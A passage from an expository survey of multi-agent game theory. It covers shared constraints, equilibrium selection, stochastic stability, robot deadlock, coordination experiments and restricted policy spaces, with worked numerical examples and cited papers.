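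Debreu's theorem also covers constraints that differ between agents, but it assumes that each agent has a feasible strategy whatever the others do. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* that safety rules often violate this assumption, because some agents' choices may leave the others with no safe reply. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (Calderón, 2023) rewrites the game with Rosen's shared constraints as an ordinary game and derives Rosen's theorem from Arrow and Debreu's.

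The matching game can fall outside both theorems. Suppose the agents randomise and the rule allows them to mismatch at most 10 per cent of the time. If they play B with probabilities *p* and *q*, the rule requires (*p* − 1/2)(*q* − 1/2) to be at least 0.2. Both probabilities must then be on the same side of 1/2, so the allowed region is not convex, because it has two separate pieces, one around (A, A) and one around (B, B). An agent whose partner plays A and B with equal probability has no feasible strategy.

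Jordan and Kamgarpour use a region of this shape to illustrate their own theorem. The theorem requires the payoffs and constraints to be concave only in each agent's own strategy. It also requires that, at every point on the region's edge, each agent has a direction of change that moves away from all the limits reached there. The proof covers each connected piece of the region separately, so each piece has an equilibrium. In a game like this one, the agents can therefore settle in either the better piece or the worse one.

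### Choosing among the equilibria

Shared constraints often leave a large set of equilibria, which *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022) describes as geometrically complex. Rosen's normalized equilibrium narrows this set by comparing the agents' Lagrange multipliers for the shared constraint. An agent's multiplier is the rate at which its payoff would rise if the constraint were relaxed slightly for that agent alone.

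With payoffs of 2*x* − *x*², an agent that takes *x* has a multiplier of 2 − 2*x*. If the agents take 0.8 and 0.2, their multipliers are 0.4 and 1.6. A normalized equilibrium fixes the ratio of the multipliers, so choosing that ratio also determines the division. If the multipliers must be equal, each agent takes 1/2 and both multipliers are 1. If agent 1's multiplier must be twice agent 2's, agent 1 takes 1/3 and agent 2 takes 2/3.

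This works because each additional unit is worth less to an agent than the one before. If each agent's payoff equals the amount it takes, both multipliers can be 1 at every full division, so requiring them to be equal rules nothing out.

Rosen therefore needs a stronger condition for uniqueness. For any two allowed profiles, each agent's change in strategy is multiplied by the change in its gain from a small further increase, and the sum of these products, with a chosen weight for each agent, must be negative. In the capacity game with payoffs of 2*x* − *x*², the sum is negative because an agent that takes more gains less from taking still more. The stag hunt fails the condition because hunting stag becomes more attractive to each hunter when both do it more often, which makes the sum positive. Conditions of this type exclude most coordination games.

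### When updating settles

In a finite game with a potential, agents who take turns best-replying settle under shared constraints for the same reason they settle when strategies are deleted. They may not reach the profile with the highest potential or a normalized equilibrium. In the capacity game, the first mover takes all the capacity under either payoff function.

Rosen's condition also ensures that a different process converges to the normalized equilibrium. In this process, all agents gradually adjust their strategies in the direction that raises their own payoffs, and a common correction keeps them within the constraint. With payoffs of 2*x* − *x*² and equal weights, the division 0.8 and 0.2 moves steadily towards equal shares. Agent 1 has to give up capacity and lose payoff, which a best-replying agent would never do.

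### A shared limit on learning agents

Learning agents often face limits on average behaviour over time, such as a maximum collision rate. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that act in a shared environment whose state changes with their actions. In a Markov potential game, when one agent alone changes its policy, its expected total reward changes by the same amount as a function of all the agents' policies, called the potential. The constrained version caps the expected total of costs that depend on everyone's actions. Any policy profile with the highest potential among those allowed is an equilibrium.

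A common approach is to replace the cap with a penalty. Each agent subtracts λ times the cost from its reward, and λ rises while the cost is above the cap and falls while it is below. This turns the problem into an ordinary potential game that the agents can learn separately. The method has a sound basis for a single agent because of strong duality, which means that at the right λ the best penalised value equals the best value the agent can get within the cap. Strong duality can fail with more than one agent, as Alatur and colleagues show with a one-state game in which both agents get the same reward.

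| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 3 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 2 | 4, with a cost of 1 |

The expected cost must not exceed 1/2. With separate policies, the agents do best when each plays 2 about 71 per cent of the time. They then both play 2 half the time and earn 3.09 on average. With a shared coin, they could both play 1 on heads and 2 on tails, which has the same expected cost and pays 3.5 on average.

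At λ = 1, the penalty method gives a value of 3.5, the shared-coin payoff. The penalty makes both matches worth 3 and leaves each mismatch worth 2. The penalised game therefore has two best outcomes: both agents always play 1, which earns less than they could within the cap, or both always play 2, which costs twice what the cap allows. With a lower λ, it is best for both to always play 2, and with a higher λ, it is best for both to always play 1. No penalty makes the allowed mixture best, because agents who randomise separately sometimes mismatch.

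Best-replying agents do no better. If both play 2, each earns 4 − λ, where λ is the penalty, and an agent that switches to 1 alone earns 2. Neither switches until λ exceeds 2, so they break the cap in every round before then. Once both have moved to 1, they stay there even if the penalty falls to zero.

Strong duality would not be enough to fix this. If the mismatches gave a reward of 3 instead of 2, strong duality would hold, but a penalty of 1 would make all four outcomes worth 3. The method would then accept any behaviour, including both agents randomising evenly. That profile is within the cap but isn't an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to always playing action 2 would raise the expected reward from 3.25 to 3.5 and stay within the cap. Earlier experiments with penalties gave good results in cooperative games but, as Alatur and colleagues note, without guarantees.

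### Updating one agent at a time

Alatur and colleagues propose an alternative that starts from an allowed profile. In each round, every agent works out an approximate best reply that respects the cap given the others' current policies, but only the agent with the largest gain switches. The new profile is allowed because the others are still using the policies against which that agent checked its new one. If two agents switched together, both might use up the same remaining allowance, as in the capacity game.

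The process stops when no agent has found a gain of more than ε/2. Until then, each switch raises the potential by more than ε/2. With *n* agents, *H* steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the potential can rise by at most *nH*, so the process ends within 2*nH*/ε rounds. With eight agents, two steps and ε = 0.1, the limit is 320 rounds. When the process stops, no agent can gain more than ε by any allowed change.

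The guarantee requires the agents to start from an allowed profile, which can be hard to compute with several constraints. With a single constraint, the designer can find such a profile by treating all the agents as a single agent and minimising the cost. Each reply must also respect the cap exactly, because agents that tolerate small violations may get stuck at a profile that breaks it.

Agents that have to learn how the environment responds need a further condition, that each can keep the cost strictly below the cap whatever the others do. The game in the table meets this condition because either agent can avoid the cost by playing 1, but the matching game with forbidden mismatches does not.

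Alatur and colleagues tested the method on two robots crossing a four-by-four grid in six steps, with an expected collision cost of at most 0.1. Over 20 runs, the robots started with no collisions and ended with a cost close to the cap. In the policies the paper shows, they collide once with probability 0.1, whereas one solution to the penalised problem makes them collide every time.

The second test had eight agents and 50 runs. In one state, the agents were penalized if more than four of them chose the same action. All eight would otherwise have chosen the most rewarding action, but they split evenly between the two most rewarding ones.

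### Learning without turns

Taking turns requires a coordinator, which may be unrealistic among competing firms. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) lets all the agents update at once. Each agent sees only its own actions and rewards, the shared state and the common cost. It adjusts its policy to raise its reward while the estimated cost is low enough, and to lower the cost when it is too high. The method also penalises large departures from the last accepted policy and leaves a margin below the cost limit.

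The agents must start strictly below the cap and be able to stay a fixed distance below a tightened version of it throughout. They must also share one cost function and all run the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues acknowledge may be a form of implicit coordination. Their proof also assumes that all the agents make the same random choice of which of their recent policies to keep.

The amount of experience needed grows roughly as 1/ε<sup>7</sup>, where ε is the permitted error, compared with 1/ε<sup>5</sup> when agents take turns. Halving ε therefore multiplies the experience needed by about 128 instead of 32. In simulations with two, four and eight factories that chose between clean and dirty production, the agents approached an equilibrium and approximately met a minimum production requirement.

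Jordan and Kamgarpour's method for potential games without changing states never breaks the constraint. It adds to each agent's payoff a small multiple η of the logarithm of the remaining allowance. This term falls without limit as the allowance runs out, and the agents take smaller steps as they approach the constraint. In the capacity game with payoffs of 2*x* − *x*² and η = 0.1, agents at a resting point of the adjusted game take about 0.454 each and leave 9 per cent of the capacity unused. With η = 0.01, they leave about 1 per cent. The extra term penalises both agents equally at the margin, so it leads to equal shares without the agents taking turns.

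The table compares what the three methods need to reach an ε-equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than ε by making an allowed change. The figures are for agents that can calculate the effects of their changes exactly.

| Method | Who updates | Main assumptions | Rounds or updates | Is the limit kept during learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alatur and colleagues | One agent at a time | Allowed start, replies that respect the cap exactly | At most 2*nH*/ε | Yes |
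| Jordan and colleagues | All at once | Start strictly below the cap, room to stay below it, one common cost, same algorithm | On the order of 1/ε<sup>4</sup> | Not guaranteed |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | All at once | Start strictly within the limits, payoffs and constraints concave in each agent's own strategy | On the order of 1/ε<sup>3</sup> | Yes |

For the two simultaneous methods, the theorems guarantee only that the agents are at an ε-equilibrium in some round of learning, which may not be the last. All three methods need an allowed starting point, and finding one is NP-hard in general. A method that stays within the allowed region also can't cross a gap in it, so in the matching game with a 10 per cent tolerance, agents that start near (A, A) will never reach (B, B) by small allowed steps.

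### Robots that bring each other to a halt

Robots with collision-avoidance software can get stuck in much the same way. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) studies robots that use control barrier functions, which measure the remaining safe distance and limit how fast it may shrink. Each robot has an intended velocity towards its goal, and its controller chooses the closest permitted velocity.

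Suppose two robots approach each other head-on at 0.5 metres per second each, with 1 metre to spare before they are too close. In a simple version of the rule, their closing speed in metres per second may not exceed the spare distance in metres. The spare distance falls to 37 centimetres after one second and 5 centimetres after three, by which time the robots have practically stopped. Each robot's goal lies straight ahead, so the permitted velocity nearest to its intended one has the same direction but a lower speed. Neither robot has a reason to step aside, and once one has stopped, stopping is a best reply for the other.

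Grover and colleagues prove that such deadlocks exist and that they lie on the boundary of the safe region, where the pull towards each robot's goal exactly balances the push from the safety constraint. They designed a procedure that gets the robots out of deadlock and to their goals without collisions, simulated it with two and three robots, and tested it on Khepera-IV robots, which are small wheeled laboratory machines. The analysis becomes roughly exponentially more complex as the number of robots grows. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) extends the geometric analysis to any number of robots and gives a decentralised procedure, also tested in simulation and on Khepera-IV robots.

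### Remedies and what they cost

The direct remedy for the matching game is a joint move, in which both agents switch to B together and so never mismatch. But they have to agree on the move and make it at the same moment, since even a short delay produces the forbidden mismatch. Searching for joint moves also takes a lot of computation, because twenty agents with two actions each have 20 possible single switches but more than a million possible joint changes.

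Prices let agents decide separately. In the capacity game with payoffs of 2*x* − *x*², a price of 1 per unit makes each agent choose 1/2, whatever the other does. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) uses the same idea for agents with linear dynamics. If the constraints are linear and all agents have the same multipliers, their generalized equilibrium is also an ordinary equilibrium of a game in which the constraints appear only as an extra cost.

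*Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) adds a virtual player to find the right price. This player gains by raising the price when the agents exceed the limit and by lowering it when they leave some of it unused. To prove a convergence rate, the paper assumes strong monotonicity, which is related to Rosen's uniqueness condition but stricter. The agents may exceed the limit while the price adjusts. In the capacity game, for example, they demand twice the capacity if the price starts at zero.

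Multipliers are less dependable when the constraints are harder to satisfy. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) gives all the robots a common multiplier and assumes that strong duality holds. A known condition would guarantee strong duality, but it requires each robot to have a strictly safe reply to anything the others do, which the paper describes as too strong a requirement for its setting.

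Changing the payoffs can't help in the matching game while the ban on mismatches is absolute, because an agent with only one permitted action plays it regardless of the payoff. The designer would first have to replace the ban with a fine. If a mismatch yields 0 before a fine of *f*, an agent at (A, A) switches alone only if it receives a bonus of more than 1 + *f* for playing B. The designer then has to tolerate at least one mismatch and give at least one bonus.

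A small asymmetry between robots is often enough to prevent deadlock. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) considers two robots at equal distances from a doorway. One speeds up and the other slows down, with the smallest total change that brings their speeds to a fixed ratio. This delays the robot that slows down.

In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) build the asymmetry into a matrix that sets how much each robot yields to each of the others. They give conditions on the matrix and on the robots' intended movements that rule out deadlock, and they tested the controller in simulation. Real robots can't brake instantly, so the controller sometimes has to relax its safety constraint slightly, however heavily the design penalises this, and the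 robots need a larger safety margin as a result.

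## Which equilibrium the agents settle on, and when a restriction helps

When agents in the stag hunt take turns choosing best replies, they settle on an equilibrium, but which one depends on their initial strategies. Suppose each member of a large population plays against everyone else, with Skyrms's payoffs. Stag is again the best reply when more than three quarters of the others hunt stag. Everyone therefore ends up hunting stag if 80 per cent do so at first, but hunting hare if only 70 per cent do.

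An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. The hare equilibrium is worse for everyone, but its basin covers three quarters of the possible starting shares.

### Counting errors

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) adds rare errors to a process of this kind. Errors never stop, so the population can always leave an equilibrium, but some equilibria take more errors to leave than others. If 101 hunters all play Stag, 25 must switch to Hare by mistake before Hare is as good as Stag for the rest. Leaving the all-Hare equilibrium takes 75 mistaken switches to Stag.

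If each error has a small probability ε, the chance of leaving Stag shrinks like ε<sup>25</sup> and the chance of leaving Hare like ε<sup>75</sup>. As ε approaches zero, the population therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share of the time doesn't vanish in this limit. In symmetric games with two strategies and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable in a large enough population, and the other is not, because fewer than half the agents have to err for the population to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium, while more than half have to err for it to leave.

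Young reached the same result for such games in 1993 with a different model, in which agents best-reply to a random sample of recent play. Log-linear learning also leads to Hare, where the potential is highest. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023) show in *Some coordination problems are harder than others* that in networks of two-action coordination games, an efficient method can find the profile with the highest potential, but finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. It can be easier to calculate which equilibrium errors will lead the agents to than which one would be best for them.

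The long-run outcome may take a very long time to arrive. If each of the 101 hunters errs with probability 1 per cent in each round, the chance that at least 25 err in the same round is below one in 10<sup>26</sup>. A population that starts out hunting stag would therefore, in practice, keep hunting stag.

### When the count changes

*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys several objections to this theory, using a version of the game in which a hare hunter gets only 2 when its partner hunts stag. Hare is still risk-dominant, but the error counts are closer. Among 101 hunters, it takes 40 errors to leave Stag and 60 to leave Hare.

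Bergin and Lipman objected that error rates may depend on how satisfied the agents are. If errors have probability ε when everyone hunts hare and only ε² when everyone hunts stag, the 40 errors needed to leave Stag are as unlikely as 80 errors of probability ε, and Stag becomes the stable outcome.

Kim and Wong's objection bears directly on restricted strategy sets. They add a third action that is worse than the other two whatever the partner does. This action could be called Sabotage, and it might give the saboteur −900, a partner who hunts hare −600 and a partner who hunts stag −300. If everyone hunts hare and one agent plays Sabotage by mistake, the others average −3.03 from Hare and −3.00 from Stag, so they switch to Stag. Once enough of them have switched, they keep playing Stag after the saboteur stops.

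Leaving Hare now takes one error, while leaving Stag still takes 40. If a designer deletes Sabotage, the pure equilibria stay the same because Sabotage is never a best reply, as explained in the first section. But the stochastically stable outcome changes from Stag to Hare, which is worse for everyone.

The number of errors needed changes again if hunters stand in a ring and each plays only with its two neighbours. Hare is the best reply when one of the two hunts hare, so a single error can spread round the whole ring, while leaving Hare takes at least 50 errors. The waiting time no longer grows with the population, and for large populations the result holds despite the objections of Bergin and Lipman and of Kim and Wong. Limiting whom the hunters meet brings them to the worse convention much sooner. *Building Stable Conventions* cites an earlier proof that the risk-dominant convention is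 stochastically stable on every network, under best replies with uniform errors.

| Setting with 101 hunters | Errors needed to leave Stag | Errors needed to leave Hare | Stable convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | 40 | 60 | Hare |
| Errors rarer when all hunt stag | Equivalent to 80 | 60 | Stag |
| Sabotage available | 40 | 1 | Stag |
| Ring with two neighbours each | 1 | At least 50 | Hare |

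### When agents can move together

All these counts assume that agents err independently. If two hare hunters agree to switch to stag together, both gain, but the standard theory counts their joint move as two separate mistakes. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton, 2008) makes profitable joint moves more likely than unprofitable errors. In a game with two agents and two strategies each, its process selects the strict equilibrium that is better for both agents, or the risk-dominant one if neither is better for both.

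Suppose errors have probability ε and joint moves have probability ε<sup>λ</sup>, so that a smaller λ makes joint moves more common. In Young's model with samples of 20 past plays, 5 errors can dislodge Stag and 15 joint moves can dislodge Hare. Newton's condition for selecting Stag in the original stag hunt becomes λ ≤ 1/3. If errors have probability 1/1,000, joint moves need a probability of at least 1/10.

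In *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, Avrachenkov and Singh (2015) obtain a similar result for a process in which a random group forms at each step and changes strategies only if all its members gain. With rare mistakes, this process selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-strategy coordination games.

With three agents, however, moves by pairs can lead everyone to a worse outcome. In an example from Newton, three agents earn 4 each at one profile. Two of them can switch together and earn 5 each, which leaves the third with 0. The third then switches, and all three earn 3 each. No pair can gain by leaving this equilibrium, so all three must move together to return to the first profile. Since Newton assumes that larger groups agree less often than smaller ones, the process selects the outcome that pays 3.

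### The minimum-effort experiments

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested how people choose among equilibria when some are better for everyone than others. Each member of a group chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned the following amount in dollars.

payoff = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

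If everyone chooses effort 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Any effort level is an equilibrium when everyone chooses it, because a member who alone goes one level higher pays 10 cents more and gains nothing, while one who goes one level lower saves 10 cents but loses 20. The best reply is always to match the lowest effort among the others.

The main sessions had seven groups of 14 to 16 people, 107 in all, who played ten rounds and learned the group's lowest effort after each. In the first round, 33 people chose an effort of 7 and only 2 chose 1. Anyone who chose 7 in a group whose lowest effort was 1 earned 10 cents. In the tenth round, 72 per cent chose 1.

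As the fourth section described, pairs tended towards 7, and so did large groups when effort was free. But a few rounds of success did not give the large groups a lasting convention, and they soon fell back to low effort when the experimenters made effort costly again.

Group size matters so much because of the payoff formula. Raising one's effort by one level costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents if everyone else chooses at least the new level, so it pays only if the probability that they all do is above one half. In a pair, the partner must be more likely than not to do so. In a group of 15, if the others choose independently, each of the 14 must do so with a probability above 95 per cent.

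The number of mistakes needed to change the outcome also differs between pairs and larger groups. One person's mistake can lower a group's effort, but raising it takes mistakes by all but one member. With three or more members, the lowest effort is therefore the only stochastically stable outcome. In a pair, one mistake is enough in either direction, so all seven levels are equally stable. The theory fits the large groups but doesn't explain why pairs favour 7. People in a lasting pair may be looking ahead. Choosing 7 against a partner at 1 costs 60 cents in that round, but if the partner follows, both earn 60 cents more in every later round.

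### Changing the stakes or the size of the group

Later experiments tested ways to get groups out of low effort or to stop them from falling into it. *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006) used groups of four, whose members chose efforts from 0 to 40 in steps of 10. Each unit of effort cost the member who chose it 5 points, and each unit of the group's lowest effort paid every member a bonus. Groups typically settled on low effort when the bonus was 6 points. Coordination improved after the experimenters raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points.

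Large increases worked no better than small ones, and groups that had reached higher effort mostly maintained it when the bonus fell again. Counting errors would not have predicted any improvement, because at each of these bonuses one error is still enough to move a group of four to lower effort, while moving it to higher effort still takes three. The potential would not have predicted it either, since it would favour high effort only if the bonus exceeded 20 points, the cost of one more unit from all four members. The higher bonus may have worked by giving everyone a reason to change in the same round.

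In *One Step at a Time* (2020), Ye, Zheng and colleagues restricted the stakes for some groups at first. In each round, members of a group chose whether to contribute a fixed amount, and the project succeeded only if all of them did. Some groups faced a high amount throughout, some started with a low amount and jumped to the high one, and others started low and reached the high amount in small steps. The groups whose stakes rose in small steps coordinated best once the stakes were high.

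Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, restricted the number of people instead, starting with pairs and slowly growing the groups to 12. Some of these groups kept up higher efforts than groups that began with 12 members, provided that newcomers had seen how the others had played. Both restrictions were temporary, and people who had coordinated while it was easy could continue to do so when the game became harder.

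### Giving up an option

An agent may also gain from a permanent restriction on itself. In Bach or Stravinsky, also known as the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

| | Agent 2 chooses Bach | Agent 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses Bach** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Matching on either option is an equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent chooses its own favourite with probability 10/17, and they choose different options so often that each averages only about 4.1. If agent 1 can choose only Bach, agent 2's best reply is always Bach, so agent 1 gets 10 and agent 2 gets 7. The restriction helps agent 1, and agent 2 also does better than in the mixed equilibrium.

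Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment a central theme of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that a bargainer can gain strength by visibly giving up the freedom to back down. Agents that simply best-reply don't need to know about the commitment, because they see agent 1 choosing Bach every time and respond to that.

A limit on an agent's abilities can have the same effect as a deliberate promise. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus Unbounded Rationality*, study a repeated game between an unrestricted player and one that can use only the strategies of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The unrestricted player has a single strategy that does well against every such machine, which is to work out which machine it faces and then best-reply. In some games the restricted player can exploit this. For instance, a machine that always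 plays Bach gets its favourite concert nearly every time against such an opponent.

The advantage disappears if both agents do this. If agent 1 can choose only Bach and agent 2 only Stravinsky, each gets 0 in every round. Either restriction alone would have left both agents better off than frequent mismatches, but together they rule out both original equilibria.

### Social laws

A designer can avoid such clashes by choosing the restrictions for all the agents at once. *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies rules, set before the agents start to act, that forbid certain actions in certain situations. Traffic laws are rules of this kind, and drivers restricted to one side of the road don't have to negotiate with each oncoming car.

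In the formal model, each agent is in one of finitely many states, and the result of its action can depend on what the others do. A social law is a list of actions, each with a condition under which it is forbidden. The designer also names some focal states, which agents may need to reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a plan that uses only permitted actions and is sure to reach any other focal state as long as the others obey the law.

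Every prohibition makes the other agents more predictable, which helps a plan succeed, but it also removes actions that the plan might have needed. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that deciding whether a useful law exists is NP-complete, so it is as hard in general as deciding whether a colour game on a directed graph has an equilibrium. However, the designer solves the problem once, and the agents then do not have to solve it while they are moving.

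One of their examples concerns robots on a square grid. The law requires every robot to move one cell at each step, all in the same direction, along a closed tour that visits every cell once. Two robots therefore never enter the same cell at the same time, and each eventually passes through every cell.

Following the tour can make journeys long. On a ten-by-ten grid, a robot may need 99 steps to reach the cell just behind it on the tour, whereas a robot alone on the grid could reach any cell in at most 18. Shoham and Tennenholtz also give more elaborate traffic laws with shorter routes. Robots following the tour can't collide and never have to stop for one another, so the deadlocks described in the last section can't occur. This works only if all the robots keep moving, because one that breaks down blocks the route.

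### Limits on partners

In a ring where hunters can't choose their neighbours, a single mistake is enough to spread Hare. Stag, the better convention, is in a much stronger position if agents can choose whom to play with. Weidenholzer describes models in which agents can move between several locations and change their action. An agent surrounded by hare hunters then has no reason to join them, because it can move to a location where others hunt stag, and so the locations where people hunt hare empty out. If some agents can't move, they may get stuck there, and both conventions survive.

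Limiting the number of partners can help in the same way. In *Constrained Interactions and Social Coordination*, Staudigl and Weidenholzer (2014) let agents choose both an action and their partners. They find that the payoff-dominant convention prevails under a wider range of payoffs and linking costs when each agent can support only a few links.

A simplified version of Weidenholzer's game shows why. Each of the 101 hunters chooses two partners and earns only from those two links, which are free. If everyone hunts hare and two hunters switch to Stag by mistake, any other hunter can link to those two and earn 8 from Stag, compared with at most 6 from Hare, so others switch and Stag spreads.

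Going back to Hare is much harder and takes 99 errors. A hunter with a short list of partners can ignore the many who hunt hare, and so keeps hunting stag as long as two others do. When everyone had to play with everyone else, it took 60 errors to leave Hare and 40 to leave Stag.

Costly links can have a similar effect. If a link costs 3.5, only a link between two stag hunters is worth having. Weidenholzer reports that in two models of this type, low linking costs lead to the risk-dominant convention and high costs to the payoff-dominant one. In a third model, by Jackson and Watts, either convention can be stable when costs are high, so whether high costs help depends on how agents form their links.

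### An extra action that nobody ends up using

Adding options can also solve the problem these restrictions address. Castro (2023), in *Learning coordination through new actions*, shows that giving one of two agents a third action can lead both to that agent's favourite equilibrium, where neither uses the new action.

In her stag hunt, each agent gets 10 if both hunt stag and 5 if both hunt hare. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter 8. Agent 2 can now also hunt partridge. Her conditions allow a range of payoffs, including the following.

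| | Agent 2 hunts Hare | Agent 2 hunts Stag | Agent 2 hunts Partridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts Hare** | 5, 5 | 8, 1 | 1, 6 |
| **Agent 1 hunts Stag** | 1, 8 | 10, 10 | 2, 9 |

If both agents start by hunting hare, agent 2 switches to Partridge, which raises its payoff from 5 to 6. Agent 1 then switches to Stag, which now pays it 2, while Hare would pay 1. Agent 2's best reply to Stag is Stag, so they end up with 10 each. Without Partridge, both would keep hunting hare.

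Castro's theorem is about replicator dynamics, in which an action's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. The theorem requires the new action to give agent 2 a higher payoff than the bad equilibrium does when agent 1 plays its part in that equilibrium, and a lower payoff than the good equilibrium does when agent 1 plays its part in that one. It also requires agent 1 to prefer its part in the good equilibrium whenever agent 2 uses the new action.

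A further condition on agent 2's payoffs requires 42 − 2*x* − 4*y* to be negative in this stag hunt, where *x* and *y* are the payoffs from playing Partridge against Hare and Stag. Here *x* is 6 and *y* is 9, so the expression equals −6 and the condition holds. Play then converges to both agents hunting stag from every starting point at which all the actions are in use.

Castro accepts that the condition on agent 1 may seem implausible, since a lone stag hunter normally catches nothing and agent 1 would rather hunt hare while its partner hunts partridge. Castro suggests that a planner could compensate agent 1. Without compensation, agent 1 hunting hare while agent 2 hunts partridge is also an equilibrium. The method also requires that only one agent get the extra action, because the coordination problem remains if both do. In Bach or Stravinsky, giving one agent an extra action, such as going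 to the cinema, can lead both agents to that agent's favourite concert, much as a commitment would.

Whether an extra action helps can depend on how the agents learn. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, compare best replies with replicator dynamics in large populations. In symmetric games with two actions, the two rules lead to the same equilibrium whenever they start from the same point. With a third action, they can lead to different equilibria from almost every starting point. Golman and Page prove this with a family of games that includes this one, where each entry is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

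| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **Action 2** | −998 | 2 | 2 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game has one equilibrium where everyone plays action 1 and gets a payoff of 1, and another where everyone plays action 2 and gets a payoff of 2. If a third of the population starts with each action, action 3 is the best reply because it avoids the large losses. As agents move to it, action 1 becomes rare. Once action 1's share falls below 0.2 per cent, action 2 is safe enough to be the best reply, and everyone ends up playing it. About 92 per cent of starting points lead to action 2 in this way.

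If the agents lose action 3, best replies lead to action 2 only when fewer than about 1.2 per cent of them start with action 1. From all other starting points, they reach the equilibrium with half the payoff. Under replicator dynamics, having action 3 does not help the agents reach action 2 when all three actions start with equal shares. Action 2 loses so much at first that it almost dies out before action 1 becomes rare, and action 1 then takes over.

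### What separates a helpful restriction from a harmful one

In the minimum-effort game, forbidding three effort levels can help or harm, depending on which three. If a rule forbids efforts 1 to 3, the worst equilibrium payoff rises from $0.70 to $1.00 and the best is still $1.30. If it forbids efforts 5 to 7, the best equilibrium payoff falls to $1.00 and the worst is still $0.70. A restriction most clearly helps when it removes the bad equilibria and keeps every strategy used in the good one.

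That test isn't enough, because Sabotage, Partridge, and the third action in Golman and Page's game are not part of any pure equilibrium but still affect best replies before play settles. A designer who deletes an action because nobody uses it may remove the only way for agents to leave a bad convention. To check, the designer has to follow the best replies, or count the errors, with and without that action.

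The number of restricted agents also matters. In a pair, binding one hunter to Stag is enough to make the other choose Stag. Among 101 hunters with Skyrms's payoffs who all start with Hare, a designer has to bind 76 before the rest strictly prefer Stag. The rest then switch, and everyone is better off. If only 50 are bound, the other 51 keep hunting hare and still earn 3, while the bound hunters average 1.96, less than they earned before the restriction.

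## Whether equilibria survive when policies are restricted

A ban on low effort is easy to analyse because a strategy in the minimum-effort game is a single number. A learning agent usually chooses a policy, and many restrictions link its behaviour in one situation to its behaviour in another. Bowling and Veloso (2004), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, ask whether equilibria still exist when agents are restricted in this way.

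### Games with several states

They work with stochastic games, in which play moves between a finite number of states. In each state, the agents simultaneously choose actions, which determine their immediate payoffs and the probabilities of moving to each state next. In the discounted version, a payoff *t* steps ahead counts γ<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as an immediate one, where γ is between 0 and 1. Each agent tries to maximise its expected total from a given starting state. A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, and one with a single state is an ordinary game played repeatedly.

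Fink proved in 1964 that every finite discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium in which each agent's action probabilities depend only on the current state. His theorem assumes that an agent can choose any probabilities in each state.

### Two models of a limitation

Some limitations are equivalent to a change in the game. Suppose a robot's steering breaks, so that turning left has the same effect as standing still. The robot is then an unrestricted agent in a new stochastic game, which Bowling and Veloso call the implicit game. Fink's theorem applies to the implicit game, so an equilibrium exists.

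Even when an equilibrium exists under restricted policies, it may be a poor one. Forced exploration, where an agent must act at random some of the time, also creates an implicit game. If both stag hunters must choose at random 60 per cent of the time, neither can hunt stag more than 70 per cent of the time. Stag then yields at most 2.8 against 3 for Hare, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose Hare whenever they are free to choose.

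Other limitations can't be expressed by deleting actions from individual states. For example, a robot whose sensors can't tell two corridors apart must use the same action probabilities in both. It can still turn left in either corridor, but not more often in one than in the other.

Bowling and Veloso define a restricted policy space as any non-empty, closed set of policies. An agent's restricted best reply is a policy in its set that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. In a restricted equilibrium, every agent plays a restricted best reply. An equilibrium of the full game survives the restriction if all its policies remain available, just as it survives the deletion of strategies it doesn't use.

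### Why Q-learners may never settle

Rock-paper-scissors has no restricted equilibrium if both agents must use deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. In each of the nine combinations of actions, at least one agent isn't winning and could win by switching.

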